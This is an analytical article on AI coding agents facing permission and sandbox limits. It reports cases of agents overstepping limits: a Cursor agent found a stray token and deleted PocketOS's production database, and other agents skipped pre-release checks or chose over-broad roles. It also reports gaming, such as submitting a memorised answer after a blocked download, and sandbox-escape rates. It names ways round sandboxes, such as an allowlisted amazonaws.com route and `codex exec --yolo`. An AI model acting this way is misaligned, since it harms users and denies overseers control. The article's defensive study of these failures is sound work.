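A server can request more access than a call needs. The client has to treat the scopes in the error as necessary, and it usually can't check whether a smaller set would do. If the server names no scopes when the client first connects, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. Under MCP, that list is meant to cover only basic functions, but a careless developer might include every scope.

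Even when the server asks for the right scope, that scope can be too coarse. *OAuthHub* (2026) analyzed 11 randomly selected apps that use Google accounts and concluded that Google's scopes weren't fine-grained enough, so apps had to fetch raw data and filter it themselves.

A hostile server could falsely report a missing scope, much as a hostile script can fake a sandbox error. The attacker would gain less, though, because MCP ties each token to one server. The new token would not give access to the user's files or other accounts.

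InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Optional OAuth Scopes, Letting Developers Mark What Users May Decline* (2026) explains that agents tend to request every scope they might need. By declining some of them, users can limit the damage an agent could do. Since August, Cloudflare has let users of its MCP server deselect optional scopes (Cloudflare, 2026). If a later call needs a deselected scope, the user has to authorize the client again.

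That means more consent screens. Carleton (2026), in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, lists repeated consent prompts among the main complaints about MCP and presents an extension that lets an organization grant access centrally, so employees get their tools at first login. But someone then has to choose the permissions before knowing what any particular task will need.

Sometimes a server hides the resources or tools that an agent could request access to. It may return a 404 for a resource that exists, and Vuppala's catalogue shows Emily only the dashboards she is allowed to discover. An MCP server may also list only the tools that the client's current scopes permit. If a "delete event" tool isn't listed, the model won't call it, so the server never sends the error that would name the missing scope. The agent may then conclude that the service can't delete events. It should tell the user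 that it found no such tool, which leaves open the possibility that a permission is missing.

A server also can't know what the user intended. WorkOS, a company that sells sign-in software, gives the example of an agent that calls a tool named `delete_production_database`. The user granted the necessary scope three hours earlier, so the token is valid and the call succeeds. Bertocci and Campbell's error would let a server demand a fresh sign-in first, but MCP has no standard way to do this, because its step-up procedure covers only scopes. Even a fresh sign-in would prove only that the user is present. Vuppala proposes having the user confirm the specific action and, for risky actions, requiring something the agent can't produce, such as a tap on a passkey.

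All of this assumes a user is there to respond. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers acknowledged in their August 2026 roadmap that its authorization still depends on a person approving access in a browser, while more and more agents run in the cloud for users who aren't present. They plan a standard way for these agents to identify themselves and to pass narrower authority to other agents.

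## Boundary-Bench: twelve agents that could not get more access

When no user is present, an agent that lacks access has to work within its limits or give up. In August 2026, Davidovich and colleagues published an experiment on agents in this position. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they saw each limit only as a system error, and they could not ask for more access. All four authors work for Accomplish AI, which paid for the experiment. Their test software, Boundary-Bench, is open source.

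### Three levels of restriction

The agents worked on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 terminal tasks such as compiling a program, setting up a web server or recovering lost work in Git. A test program checks the result of each task. The researchers tested twelve pairs of model and harness: three OpenAI models in Codex, four Anthropic models in Claude Code, Grok 4.5 in xAI's Grok Build, and Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7 Max and MiniMax M3 in a harness called Terminus-2. Each pair tried every task three times at each of three levels, for a total of 9,612 trials.

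| Level | Account | Network | Where the agent can write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Administrator | Open | Anywhere |
| Non-root | Ordinary user | Open | Wherever that user has the right |
| Strictest | Ordinary user, with every route to more privilege closed | 205 approved domains | Project folder, temporary folders and some caches |

At the middle level, every denial was a permission failure, since only the account's rights had changed. The strictest level added confinement failures. Its list of approved domains, taken from the default list for the web version of Claude Code, covers the main code hosts and package archives. The researchers deliberately left out the other sites that the tasks' official solutions use. Before each trial, they ran checks that tried to get around the limits, and they discarded the machine if a limit didn't hold.

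### What the limits cost

Seven tasks were impossible at the strictest level. The other 82 were still possible, though 32 of them needed a different method from the official solution. The table shows how trials of those 82 tasks ended.

| Level | Success | Wrong solution | Ran out of time | Early stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 72.5% | 12.8% | 12.0% | 2.4% |
| Non-root | 66.9% | 15.5% | 14.5% | 2.6% |
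| Strictest | 65.1% | 15.5% | 16.4% | 2.7% |

Most of the loss already appeared at the middle level, where the agents lacked only administrator rights. Many official solutions begin by installing software system-wide, which an ordinary user can't do.

The agents rarely gave up quickly, but the "early stop" column doesn't show how often they gave up honestly. A failed trial counted as an early stop only if its running time was in the shortest tenth for that task. If an agent worked for twenty minutes and then correctly reported that a blocked host had prevented the download, the trial counted as a wrong solution.

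On the 50 tasks whose official solution still worked under the strictest limits, success fell from 73.8% at the control level, which gave full access, to 71.8% under limits, a difference that could be noise. On the other 32, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. For most of the tasks, removing every limit would therefore have exposed the machine to more risk for little or no gain. If a known solution exists, an organisation can run it under the limits before any agent starts. A failure shows which folder or host the task might need, and someone can consider allowing it in advance.

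With the limits in place, the pairs' success rates across all 89 tasks fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and their costs rose by 16% to 167%. The table shows four of the twelve pairs. Its last column is the difference between the published costs for 89 tasks and for 82 tasks.

| Model and harness | Success, control to strictest | Cost of one pass through 89 tasks | Part spent on the seven impossible tasks |
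|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | 82.0% to 74.9% | $46.20 to $123.49 | $1.28 to $47.85 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 83.9% to 74.2% | $45.59 to $58.88 | $3.94 to $7.21 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, Codex | 71.9% to 53.9% | $13.28 to $15.41 | $0.74 to $1.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 73.4% to 55.1% | $113.89 to $138.21 | $9.63 to $13.18 |

Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, and its cost rose the most. Its persistence helped somewhat on the 82 solvable tasks, where its success rate fell by only 2.4 points. But about 60% of its extra spending went on the seven tasks it had no permitted way to complete.

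Each result is for a model paired with a particular harness, such as Codex or Grok Build, so the results are weak evidence about a model on its own. Without any limits, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded 71.9% of the time in Codex but only 34.5% in Grok Build. With only three trials per task, small differences between pairs may also be due to chance.

### Retries and workarounds

The researchers had complete records for 2,051 of the trials at the strictest level. About a third of these met at least one denial.

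| What was blocked | Trials affected | Average denials in those trials |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 500 | 10.5 |
| Privilege | 283 | 1.4 |
| Files | 158 | 1.0 |

The researchers estimate that 62% of the network denials were repeat attempts to reach a destination already blocked in the same trial. One trial had 171 network denials. Many package installers retry failed downloads automatically, and the records don't show which retries the model chose to make. Part of the gap between network and file denials may also come from how they were counted. The proxy logged network denials directly, while the researchers inferred file denials from the agents' transcripts and merged repeated errors from one operation.

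Still, the difference makes sense. "Read-only file system" sounds final, and the researchers found no repeated attempts after errors of that kind. A refused connection or an unexplained 403 can look like a temporary fault.

To find out where the extra money went, Davidovich and colleagues examined two tasks using GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex. One was to compile CompCert, a C compiler, and the other was to train an image classifier with Caffe, an old machine-learning program. They ran each task 100 times without limits and 100 times under the strictest limits, then read all 200 restricted runs.

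The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks. The researchers attributed almost all of the increase (97%) to workarounds, in which the agent abandoned the blocked route and compiled its tools from source code or looked for substitute data. Success held at 84% on the first task but fell from 90% to 29% on the second, where a failed run cost about as much as a successful one. Cost therefore rose by a similar multiple whether or not the workaround had a good chance of succeeding. A user who could have approved one more host might well have preferred that the agent ask for access.

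This close reading covers one pair on two tasks, which the researchers picked because the limits hurt one much more than the other. The 97% may not hold elsewhere.

### Permitted alternatives and circumvention

A workaround is acceptable only if it respects the purpose of the limit. One task asked for a statistical analysis with an R package. In 31 of the 36 trials at the strictest level, the main servers of the R archive CRAN returned a 403. The agents tried other CRAN servers until they found that an approved Linux archive carried the same package. Installing it from there was permitted, as installing R packages from conda-forge would be. Someone approved those archives so that programs on the machine could install software from them, and nothing in the policy was directed against R.

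The agents' earlier search is harder to defend. None of the CRAN servers they tried was on the allowlist. If one had been reachable by mistake, using it would have been closer to circumventing the block. An agent can avoid this by checking the approved archives first.

Some of the researchers' own solutions show how hard it can be to tell whether a workaround is acceptable. One task needs a language model from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site that is not on the approved list. The researchers downloaded identical files from Hugging Face's old storage on Amazon's cloud. The proxy allowed the download because the list approves every address ending in `amazonaws.com`.

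The download is harmless if Hugging Face was missing only because nobody had thought to add it. But if an organisation had left it out to keep unvetted models off its machines, the same download would defeat the rule. The agent would get the same 403 in both cases, so it should ask the user before taking such a route.

In another task, the official solution creates a user account and starts the standard login server as the administrator. The strictest level blocks both steps, so the researchers wrote a small login server that accepts the expected name and password even though no such account exists. This workaround is reasonable in a test whose instructions call for a login. On a company's machine, though, a rule against creating accounts probably exists to control who can log in, and this server would let in someone who isn't on the list of accounts.

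Boundary-Bench doesn't measure how often agents crossed this line. Counting denials wouldn't show it, because the count would miss any agent that got around a restriction through an approved host and include any agent that typed `sudo` (run as administrator) out of habit, without trying to evade anything.

Even a permitted alternative can leave the user with something that doesn't quite work. In the statistics task, the agents' estimates were correct in 34 of the 36 trials, but every trial failed because the agent had installed the package in a folder that only its own script referred to, so a new R session couldn't load it. An agent that installs software in an unusual place should make it available to other programs, or at least tell the user where it is.

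The opposite mistake is to reject good work because it was done in an unusual way. One official check looked for a newly built database program only in the system's usual folders, and all 36 trials at the strictest level failed. After the researchers changed the check to look in the project folder too, 81% passed.

### Seven tasks with no permitted solution

Six of the seven impossible tasks required the agent to put files in a folder that the policy had made read-only. One of these was to install the image-rendering program POV-Ray in `/usr/local/bin`. The seventh task was to find the number of tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) in a dataset on Hugging Face, which required a file that no approved site carried.

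The right response is to do whatever part of the task is still possible, then stop and report what remains. With POV-Ray, an agent could build the program in the project folder and tell the user that someone with access to `/usr/local/bin` needs to copy it there. The agent should also say that building the program doesn't complete the task.

The benchmark's checks give only a pass or a fail, so an accurate report of the block scored the same as a false claim of success. Agents appear to have kept trying despite the block. Trials of these seven tasks averaged 10.2 denials, compared with fewer than one on the tasks whose official solutions still worked.

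In 13 trials of the dataset task, the agent passed anyway by submitting the expected answer, 79586. In the trial the researchers describe in detail, the download returned a 403 error and the agent counted nothing. It may have memorised the number from its training data, though the researchers couldn't establish this. The official check only tested whether the answer file contained the number, and a user would have had no reason to doubt the answer.

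*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) argues that impossible tasks are useful because they have no valid solution, so any reported success must come from an unintended shortcut.

Agents also struggle to recognise impossible tasks when told to check for them. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, removed essential tools from 1,036 tasks and instructed each model to judge whether the task was feasible before starting. GPT-5.5 did best of the nine models but still wrongly continued in 23.5% of cases. The worst, a small Qwen model, continued in 73.9%. Human reviewers checked a sample and found that about 6% of the tasks may have been possible after all, which is far too few to explain these rates.

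### How ordinary faults compare

Researchers have also tested agents by deliberately introducing ordinary failures, which is called fault injection. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an early example, added a mistaken tool call to the history of partly finished tasks and let the agent continue. GPT-4o's success rate fell by 2 to 3 points. Some small open models lost more than 20 points when the added call had the right form but a wrong value, an error that may produce a plausible result and no error message. The models and scores are now old.

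*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents with tools that timed out, hit rate limits or returned incomplete data. Agents passed 98.75% of runs with timeouts and 93.75% of runs with rate limits, a difference of four runs out of 80. The models were again old, but the high scores are plausible because retrying usually works after a brief timeout.

Retrying won't get an agent past a sandbox limit, and agents handle persistent errors much worse than temporary ones. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in nine models. When warned that tools might fail, agents recovered from 81% of visible errors that affected a single call, but from 38% of permanent ones. Recovery included switching to another tool, or stopping when no other tool could do the job.

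A persistent error doesn't prove that a sandbox is responsible, though. For *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) collected fault reports from 1,774 MCP server projects. In the mix of faults they drew from these reports, 91% were permanent, meaning that they recurred until somebody fixed something. People are more likely to report faults that last, so the true share is probably lower. When the researchers injected this mix into agents' tool calls, the average task-completion score fell from 8.1 to 3.2 out of 10. The larger of the two models they tested was no more resilient than the smaller.

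### Telling agents about the limits, or letting them ask

Davidovich and colleagues didn't test whether knowing the limits or being able to ask for access would have helped the agents. Other experiments have tested something close to each.

Zhu and colleagues ran their tasks with and without the warning, which also suggested ways to recover. When errors were permanent and visible, the warning raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 27.0% to 39.5%. This suggests that advance notice helps, but the warning was general and didn't list any actual limits.

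Explaining a denial after it happens also seems to help. *MetaPermit* (2026) compared replies to blocked tool calls in 70 test cases with one model. After a denial, the agent still finished the user's task in 50% of cases when the reply gave structured reasons, compared with 32.5% when the reply gave only the denial. *LEANGUARD* (2026) reports a smaller effect across five models. Explanations cut blocked calls from 983 to 719, and agents recovered from 9.1% of denied actions, up from 5.5%. Overall success rose by only 2 points, which could be chance, so explanations may do more to reduce wasted effort than to help agents finish tasks.

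An error message that gives a clear cause can also make an agent stop. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (Xu and Wu, 2026) tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, that could act only through a fixed set of tools. When the message stated only that the session lacked permission, the agents ended their turn without a repair in at least 89% of trials. When it also named a login tool that would fix the problem, they recovered in 53%.

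That is very different from the long struggles in Boundary-Bench. The clearer message may partly explain the difference, but these agents also had no terminal in which to build a workaround, and most of the models were newer. The message here suggested logging in again with credentials the agent had already used. If an error message recommended a more powerful credential, an agent this ready to follow it could do real damage.

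The best evidence on asking for help comes from Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*. They broke the environments of 102 software repair tasks in various ways, for instance by making the source code read-only and transferring its ownership to the administrator's account. In runs that needed outside help, agents almost always collected enough evidence to know they needed it, typically within about eight steps. Yet a third of these runs continued to the 80-step limit.

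The researchers then gave the agents a tool called `escalate_to_human`, which hands the problem to the user but gives the agent no extra access. The share of runs that used up all their steps fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. The tool came with a message that not finishing was acceptable, which may explain some of the improvement.

Not every model benefited. Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool, and some agents handed over problems that a retry would have solved. More than a third of the requests left out some of the agent's progress, which makes it harder for a person to continue without repeating work. The main experiment shows that asking prevents wasted effort, but because using the tool ended the run, it doesn't show how many more tasks agents would have completed with a quick reply.

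The tool also reduced unsafe behaviour, such as guessing the administrator's password, reading protected credentials or disabling a test. In 3.9% of runs without the tool and 0.7% of runs with it, agents did something unsafe after they had enough evidence to know that only someone else could fix the problem. Chen and colleagues detected no unsafe requests before agents had that evidence.

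## Agents that took a stronger credential after an access error

Davidovich and colleagues removed every way for their agents to gain more privilege before the agents started work. A developer's computer usually has several, because settings files, environment variables and password stores hold the tokens that everyday tools need. After an access error, an agent on such a machine can escalate without asking anyone by sending its next request with a stronger token. A sandbox may not prevent this if, like Claude Code's, it leaves most files readable and the user has already allowed connections to the service's host.

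### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers relied on. The agent was Cursor running the model Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was on the servers of Railway, a cloud hosting company. The founder's account, Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

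1. The agent was working on a routine task in staging, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes.
2. It ran into a "credential mismatch".
3. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, which is a unit of disk storage.
4. It searched for a token that Railway's API (the interface through which programs give Railway commands) would accept, and found one in a file unrelated to the task.
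5. It sent a single delete request. The volume held the production database, and Railway deleted it immediately.

By Crane's count, the deletion took nine seconds.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, gave the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, and that nobody had told it to delete a database. He says the agent was trying to fix something unrelated but doesn't mention the mismatch, so Crane is the only source for the first steps. Neither account quotes the error.

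Without the error text, it's hard to tell whether this was an ordinary failure, such as an outdated password in the staging settings, or a permission failure, where the credential lacked some right. It's also unclear why the agent saw deleting a volume as a solution. It may have been following a common fix for test databases. Some database programs save their password to disk when they first start, so changing it later in the settings causes a mismatch. Wiping the disk, which is harmless if the database is disposable, makes the program start afresh with the new password.

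If Crane's order of events is right, the agent took the token to carry out a fix it had already chosen, not to get past the original error. It could have stopped when it chose the fix, or when it found that it lacked the access and before it went looking for a token. Reading the volume's details might have shown that the volume belonged to production. If not, the agent could have told Crane that the staging credentials didn't match, that recreating the staging volume might help, and that this would erase whatever was on it.

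When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, a "confession" that the press widely reported. The agent wrote this explanation after the fact, so it may not describe what led to the deletion. The requests the agent sent are better evidence. The agent also quoted a rule that forbids destructive *git* commands unless the user asks for them. The rule is too narrow, because its wording doesn't cover deleting a database, even though doing so plainly goes against its purpose.

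### The token, the missing delay and the backups

The agent's decision caused the deletion, but other people's decisions determined how much damage it did.

| What went wrong | What would have prevented or limited it | What Railway did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted a volume nobody had asked it to delete, using a token it had found | Asking the user | |
| The token worked across the whole account | A token limited to what the work needed | Promised to make each token's access clearer |
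| The API deleted the volume at once | The 48-hour delay that Railway's dashboard already had | Added the delay to the API |
| The volume's backups disappeared with it | A copy that the same request couldn't reach | Delayed the deletion of backups too |

Crane had created the token to add and remove custom web addresses, and didn't know it could delete anything else. He complained that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replied that Railway did have narrower tokens, limited to one workspace, one project or even a single environment such as staging. He conceded that "the path of least resistance" produced a token with more access than the work required.

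Both may be right. Abdelwahab describes the narrower tokens as limited by where they work. Only the OAuth sign-in, meant for outside apps, has detailed permissions for which actions are allowed. A token for managing the production site's web addresses has to work in production, so even the narrowest one might have been able to delete the production volume.

Crane wrote that Railway keeps a volume's backups on the volume itself, and PocketOS had to fall back on a three-month-old copy. On the Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of them, so Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway also keeps separate offsite backups in case of disasters, and according to Abdelwahab the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data,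 as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported, so the lasting loss was a few days of disruption.

Crane wants services to demand a confirmation that an agent can't complete, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message. Typing the name wouldn't stop an agent, which can type it too. A text message would, unless the agent can read the user's messages, but it would also hold up the automatic scripts that companies use to manage their servers. Railway's delay doesn't hold up those scripts, and it makes a mistaken deletion reversible. It lowers *L* in the earlier condition for escalation, *pV* > *L*, for every deletion, without anyone having to diagnose an error. It wouldn't help if the agent had used the same token to copy customer data to the wrong place, which waiting can't undo.

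Some critics said that PocketOS had given the agent too much access. "Didn't give it access, it found it," Crane answered, according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. The token was in a file the agent could read, so the agent technically had access, but it didn't have permission to use the token.

### The confused deputy

Computer security calls a program that misuses its authority in this way a "confused deputy". In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described an example, a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler could write to any file in a system folder because it recorded usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same folder. That user had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

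Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy. It had authority from the user over the user's files and its own authority over the statistics. When it asked to open a file, the request didn't specify which authority it was using, and the operating system checked only whether the compiler was allowed to write to that file.

Something similar happened at Railway. The agent's task authorized it to work only on staging, but the token it used gave it access to the entire account. Railway's API accepted the valid token and carried out the request, as it would for any script. The comparison isn't exact, because a user misdirected Hardy's compiler, whereas nobody misdirected Cursor. A closer match would be an agent that reads a stranger's support ticket saying that the administrator's token makes the login error go away. If the agent follows that advice, the stranger has in effect used a token they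 couldn't use themselves.

Hardy's remedy was to make each request carry the specific permission it relies on. The user would pass the compiler permission to write to one output file, and a user who couldn't write to the billing file would have no permission for it to pass on. Vuppala's design for Emily's dashboard applies much the same idea to an agent.

Most agents don't work like that yet, so they need to treat having a credential as separate from being allowed to use it. A token generally determines what its holder can do, but doesn't record why someone created it. Crane may never have written down what the token was for. A token on a shared machine might also belong to a colleague, in which case the service's logs would show the colleague deleting the database.

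Developers borrow tokens from nearby files all the time, but they usually know what the token is for, or whom to ask. An agent doesn't have to exhaust the user by asking about every credential. It can use the one the user named, the one in the project's instructions, or the login that a command-line tool loads by itself. Claude Code's auto mode applies a similar rule. Its reviewing model allows standard ways of logging in, but according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. That includes a token the agent found by searching after a refusal.

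An agent can exceed its authority even when it uses the right credential. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a shared cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The agent may not have needed any new access, but the user had authorised it to cancel only one particular job, and it didn't know whose job it had picked.

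### Four cases from Anthropic

The first two cases below are adapted from a log Anthropic keeps of its agents' misbehaviour inside the company. The other two come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Auto mode stopped the last two, and Anthropic designed it to stop actions like the first two.

| What failed | What the agent tried | Correct next step |
|---|---|---|
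| A request, with an authentication error | Searching environment variables and settings files for other tokens | Check that the request used the intended token, then ask the user to renew or replace it |
| A deploy command, at a check before release | Running it again with an option that skips the check | Find out what the check objected to, and fix or report it |
| An upload to an internal drive | Publishing the report on a public code-sharing site | Keep the file where it is, retry, then ask the user where to put it |
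| Nothing, as far as Anthropic reports | Choosing a role with full control of a cloud account, when the task was to set up read-only access to billing | Find a role that can only read billing data, or ask the user |

The token search most resembles the PocketOS case. Such a search can do harm even if the agent never uses what it finds, because printing a settings file copies any secrets in it into the model's conversation and possibly into logs. Anthropic's log also includes a case where an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. An agent rarely needs to see a token's value to diagnose an authentication error. It can check, without printing the token, whether the expected variable is set and whether the service accepts the token for a harmless read.

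In the deploy case, the agent did not encounter an access error. A pre-release check is meant to stop bad releases, so when it fails, it may have correctly caught one. Skipping the check is circumvention, even if the agent's account has permission to skip it. Sometimes the check itself is broken, and people who run the system do skip it for that reason. The agent could gather evidence that the check is broken, but whoever is responsible for the shared system should decide whether to skip it.

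The failed upload is an odder case because the agent's workaround would have made the report public without giving the agent any new access. If the drive was down for a few minutes, this was an ordinary failure and a retry would have worked. The agent seems to have treated "put this report on the internal drive" as "put this report somewhere people can get it", which dropped the part that kept the report private. Deleting the public copy later wouldn't have helped if someone had already read it. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

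The billing case shows that an agent can choose too much access even when no error has prompted it. Full administrative control certainly includes permission to read the bills, while a narrower role might lack a needed permission and lead to a refusal. If the agent's only aim is to finish the task without errors, the broadest role is the safest choice, much as an account-wide token was the easiest choice for Crane. Testing whether the new role can open the billing page would not reveal the excess access. The agent should also list what else the role permits before assigning it, because people won't report a problem with access they don't know they have.

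Anthropic sorts the causes of dangerous actions into four groups, two of which fit these cases. An overeager agent understands the goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve. An agent that makes an honest mistake misjudges what its action will affect, for example by assuming that a shared resource is only for testing. PocketOS looks like both, because the agent was overeager in searching for a token and mistaken in believing that the volume belonged to staging. If that belief had been correct, the production database would have survived, but the agent would still have erased a volume without asking.

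These cases come from a company explaining why customers should use its new feature, and the company chose which ones to publish. They show that agents do such things in real work, but not how often.

### How often models do it

Anthropic has tested its models for similar behavior. It ran Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Most of the scenarios could only be solved by leaving the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of all the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, released earlier that year.

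Two weeks later, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) described what appears to be the same test or a closely related one. The following details come from *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, an article on the French technology site Clubic. The researchers built 26 sandboxes from five common tools and left an easy way out of each. They gave the agent a routine maintenance task and put something useful, such as a login credential, outside the sandbox. Some messages urged the agent to look everywhere or stressed that the task was urgent, but none gave it permission to leave.

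O'Rahilly and Kaviani distinguish between an agent looking outside its task and misusing what it finds there. They count an action as misuse only when no reasonable reading of the task would allow it.

| Model | Used outside credentials or files | Misused what it found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.6% to 1.6% |
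| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6% to 1.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6% to 1.6% |

The middle column is from Help Net Security and the last is from Clubic, which gives a single range for the recent models. Those models still looked outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. In a typical case of misuse, the agent read a credential outside the sandbox and ran a command with it after concluding that its task allowed this.

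The newer models behaved much better than the older ones, but the cause is uncertain. The possibility of being in a test appeared in the four recent models' reasoning in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. O'Rahilly and Kaviani don't know how much of the newer models' restraint comes from suspicion of a test and how much from training. If suspicion explains much of it, the same models may behave worse in real work.

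In other ways the test probably exaggerates the problem. The researchers made the scenarios tempting on purpose and ran the models without the safeguards that customers get. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) notes that the rates aren't estimates of how often this happens in everyday use.

The one rough figure for everyday use comes from Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the model responses it monitored, and judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursue some other goal. But an agent may need hundreds of responses for one task. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and each response were independent, about 2% of tasks with 200 responses would include such an action. The true share could be much lower, because 0.01% is an upper limit and the actions probably cluster in a few difficult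 tasks, though monitoring can miss some.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a sandbox during a security benchmark. InfoQ's *Anthropic's Claude Breaches Sandbox During Model Security Evaluations* (2026) reported that Anthropic then audited 141,006 of its past test runs and found six in which Claude models had reached the public internet. That is about one run in 23,500, but that rate is a poor guide to what the models would do given the chance, because most of the runs presumably offered no way out.

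None of these overall rates shows whether an error makes an agent more likely to take extra access. To test this, researchers could give an agent two tools for the same job, one with narrow access and one with broad access, and make the narrow one time out once. They could then compare how often the agent used the broad tool in these runs and in runs where nothing failed. Any switch after the timeout would be a needless escalation, since retrying the narrow tool would have worked. The runs without a fault are needed because, as the billing case suggests, some agents would choose the broad tool anyway.

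Clear instructions made the models in Anthropic's test go outside the sandbox 68% to 96% less often. O'Rahilly and Kaviani described the sandbox to the models and gave them six rules, including one to stop and report when a task needed access they hadn't received. In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models a tool for reporting a weakness in the sandbox to the people who ran it, and this alone cut the rate by 7 to 33 percentage points. Chen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they let agents hand a problem to a person, so having a useful alternative to trying again seems to matter.

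The rules helped least with Mythos 5, the model that most needed them. With the rules in place, it still left the sandbox in nearly a quarter of scenarios, while the recent models did so in about 2% or fewer. For a model like that, keeping powerful tokens out of the files it can read would be safer than relying on instructions. Railway now offers agents a way to connect without a token on disk. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach, and the agent gets a token that soon expires. The user also has to revoke old account-wide tokens, because an agent with a terminal could still find one in a forgotten file. Abdelwahab's claim that the new method makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

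## Human approval: a study of 1,053 testers

Codex, Claude Code and MCP all let a person decide whether to approve some escalations. Human approval makes an escalation safer only if people refuse dangerous requests more often than harmless ones. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on how often people refuse dangerous requests.

### One dangerous prompt per session

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

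Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. Anthropic's classifier, the model that reviews commands in Claude Code's auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic published the 800 and the 6 in this table, and the other two follow from the totals.

| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

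The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still get past the classifier. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, about 5%, so these were probably harder for people to recognise as dangerous too.

Testers also refused less often as sessions went on. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the command was randomized. If it wasn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, perhaps by clicking faster, and that may explain part of the drop.

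With refusal rates this low, a user's approval is very weak evidence that a request is safe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 request in 100 is dangerous and the user approves 97% of the harmless ones. If the user refuses 13.6% of the dangerous ones, a "yes" lowers the chance that a request is dangerous from 1% to 0.89%. If the user refuses only 5%, the chance is still 0.98%. The approval prompt therefore barely changes *L*, the expected loss in the earlier condition for escalation, *pV* > *L*.

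### Approvals in everyday use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, though it earlier put the figure at 93%. Most requests are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve those, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. In Trębacz and colleagues' snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, a reviewing model approved 713 of the 720 requests to leave the sandbox (99%).

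Users reject plans much more often, turning down 39% of those Claude proposes for approval. That shows that people read plans, but not that they would notice a dangerous one, since they can object to a plan for many other reasons. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%). Only 34% said they stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

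Many users have turned off most of the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Anthropic also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules for languages such as Python, which let the agent run any script. It's unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost half let the agent run any program it writes without a prompt. If they are shares of those with a rule, about a quarter of all users do. A quarter of interactive sessions start in "bypassPermissions" mode.

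Besides the broad `python` rules at OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found a settings file that always allowed `codex exec --yolo`. This command starts another Codex with no sandbox and no approval prompts, so a sandboxed agent could use it to hand off any task.

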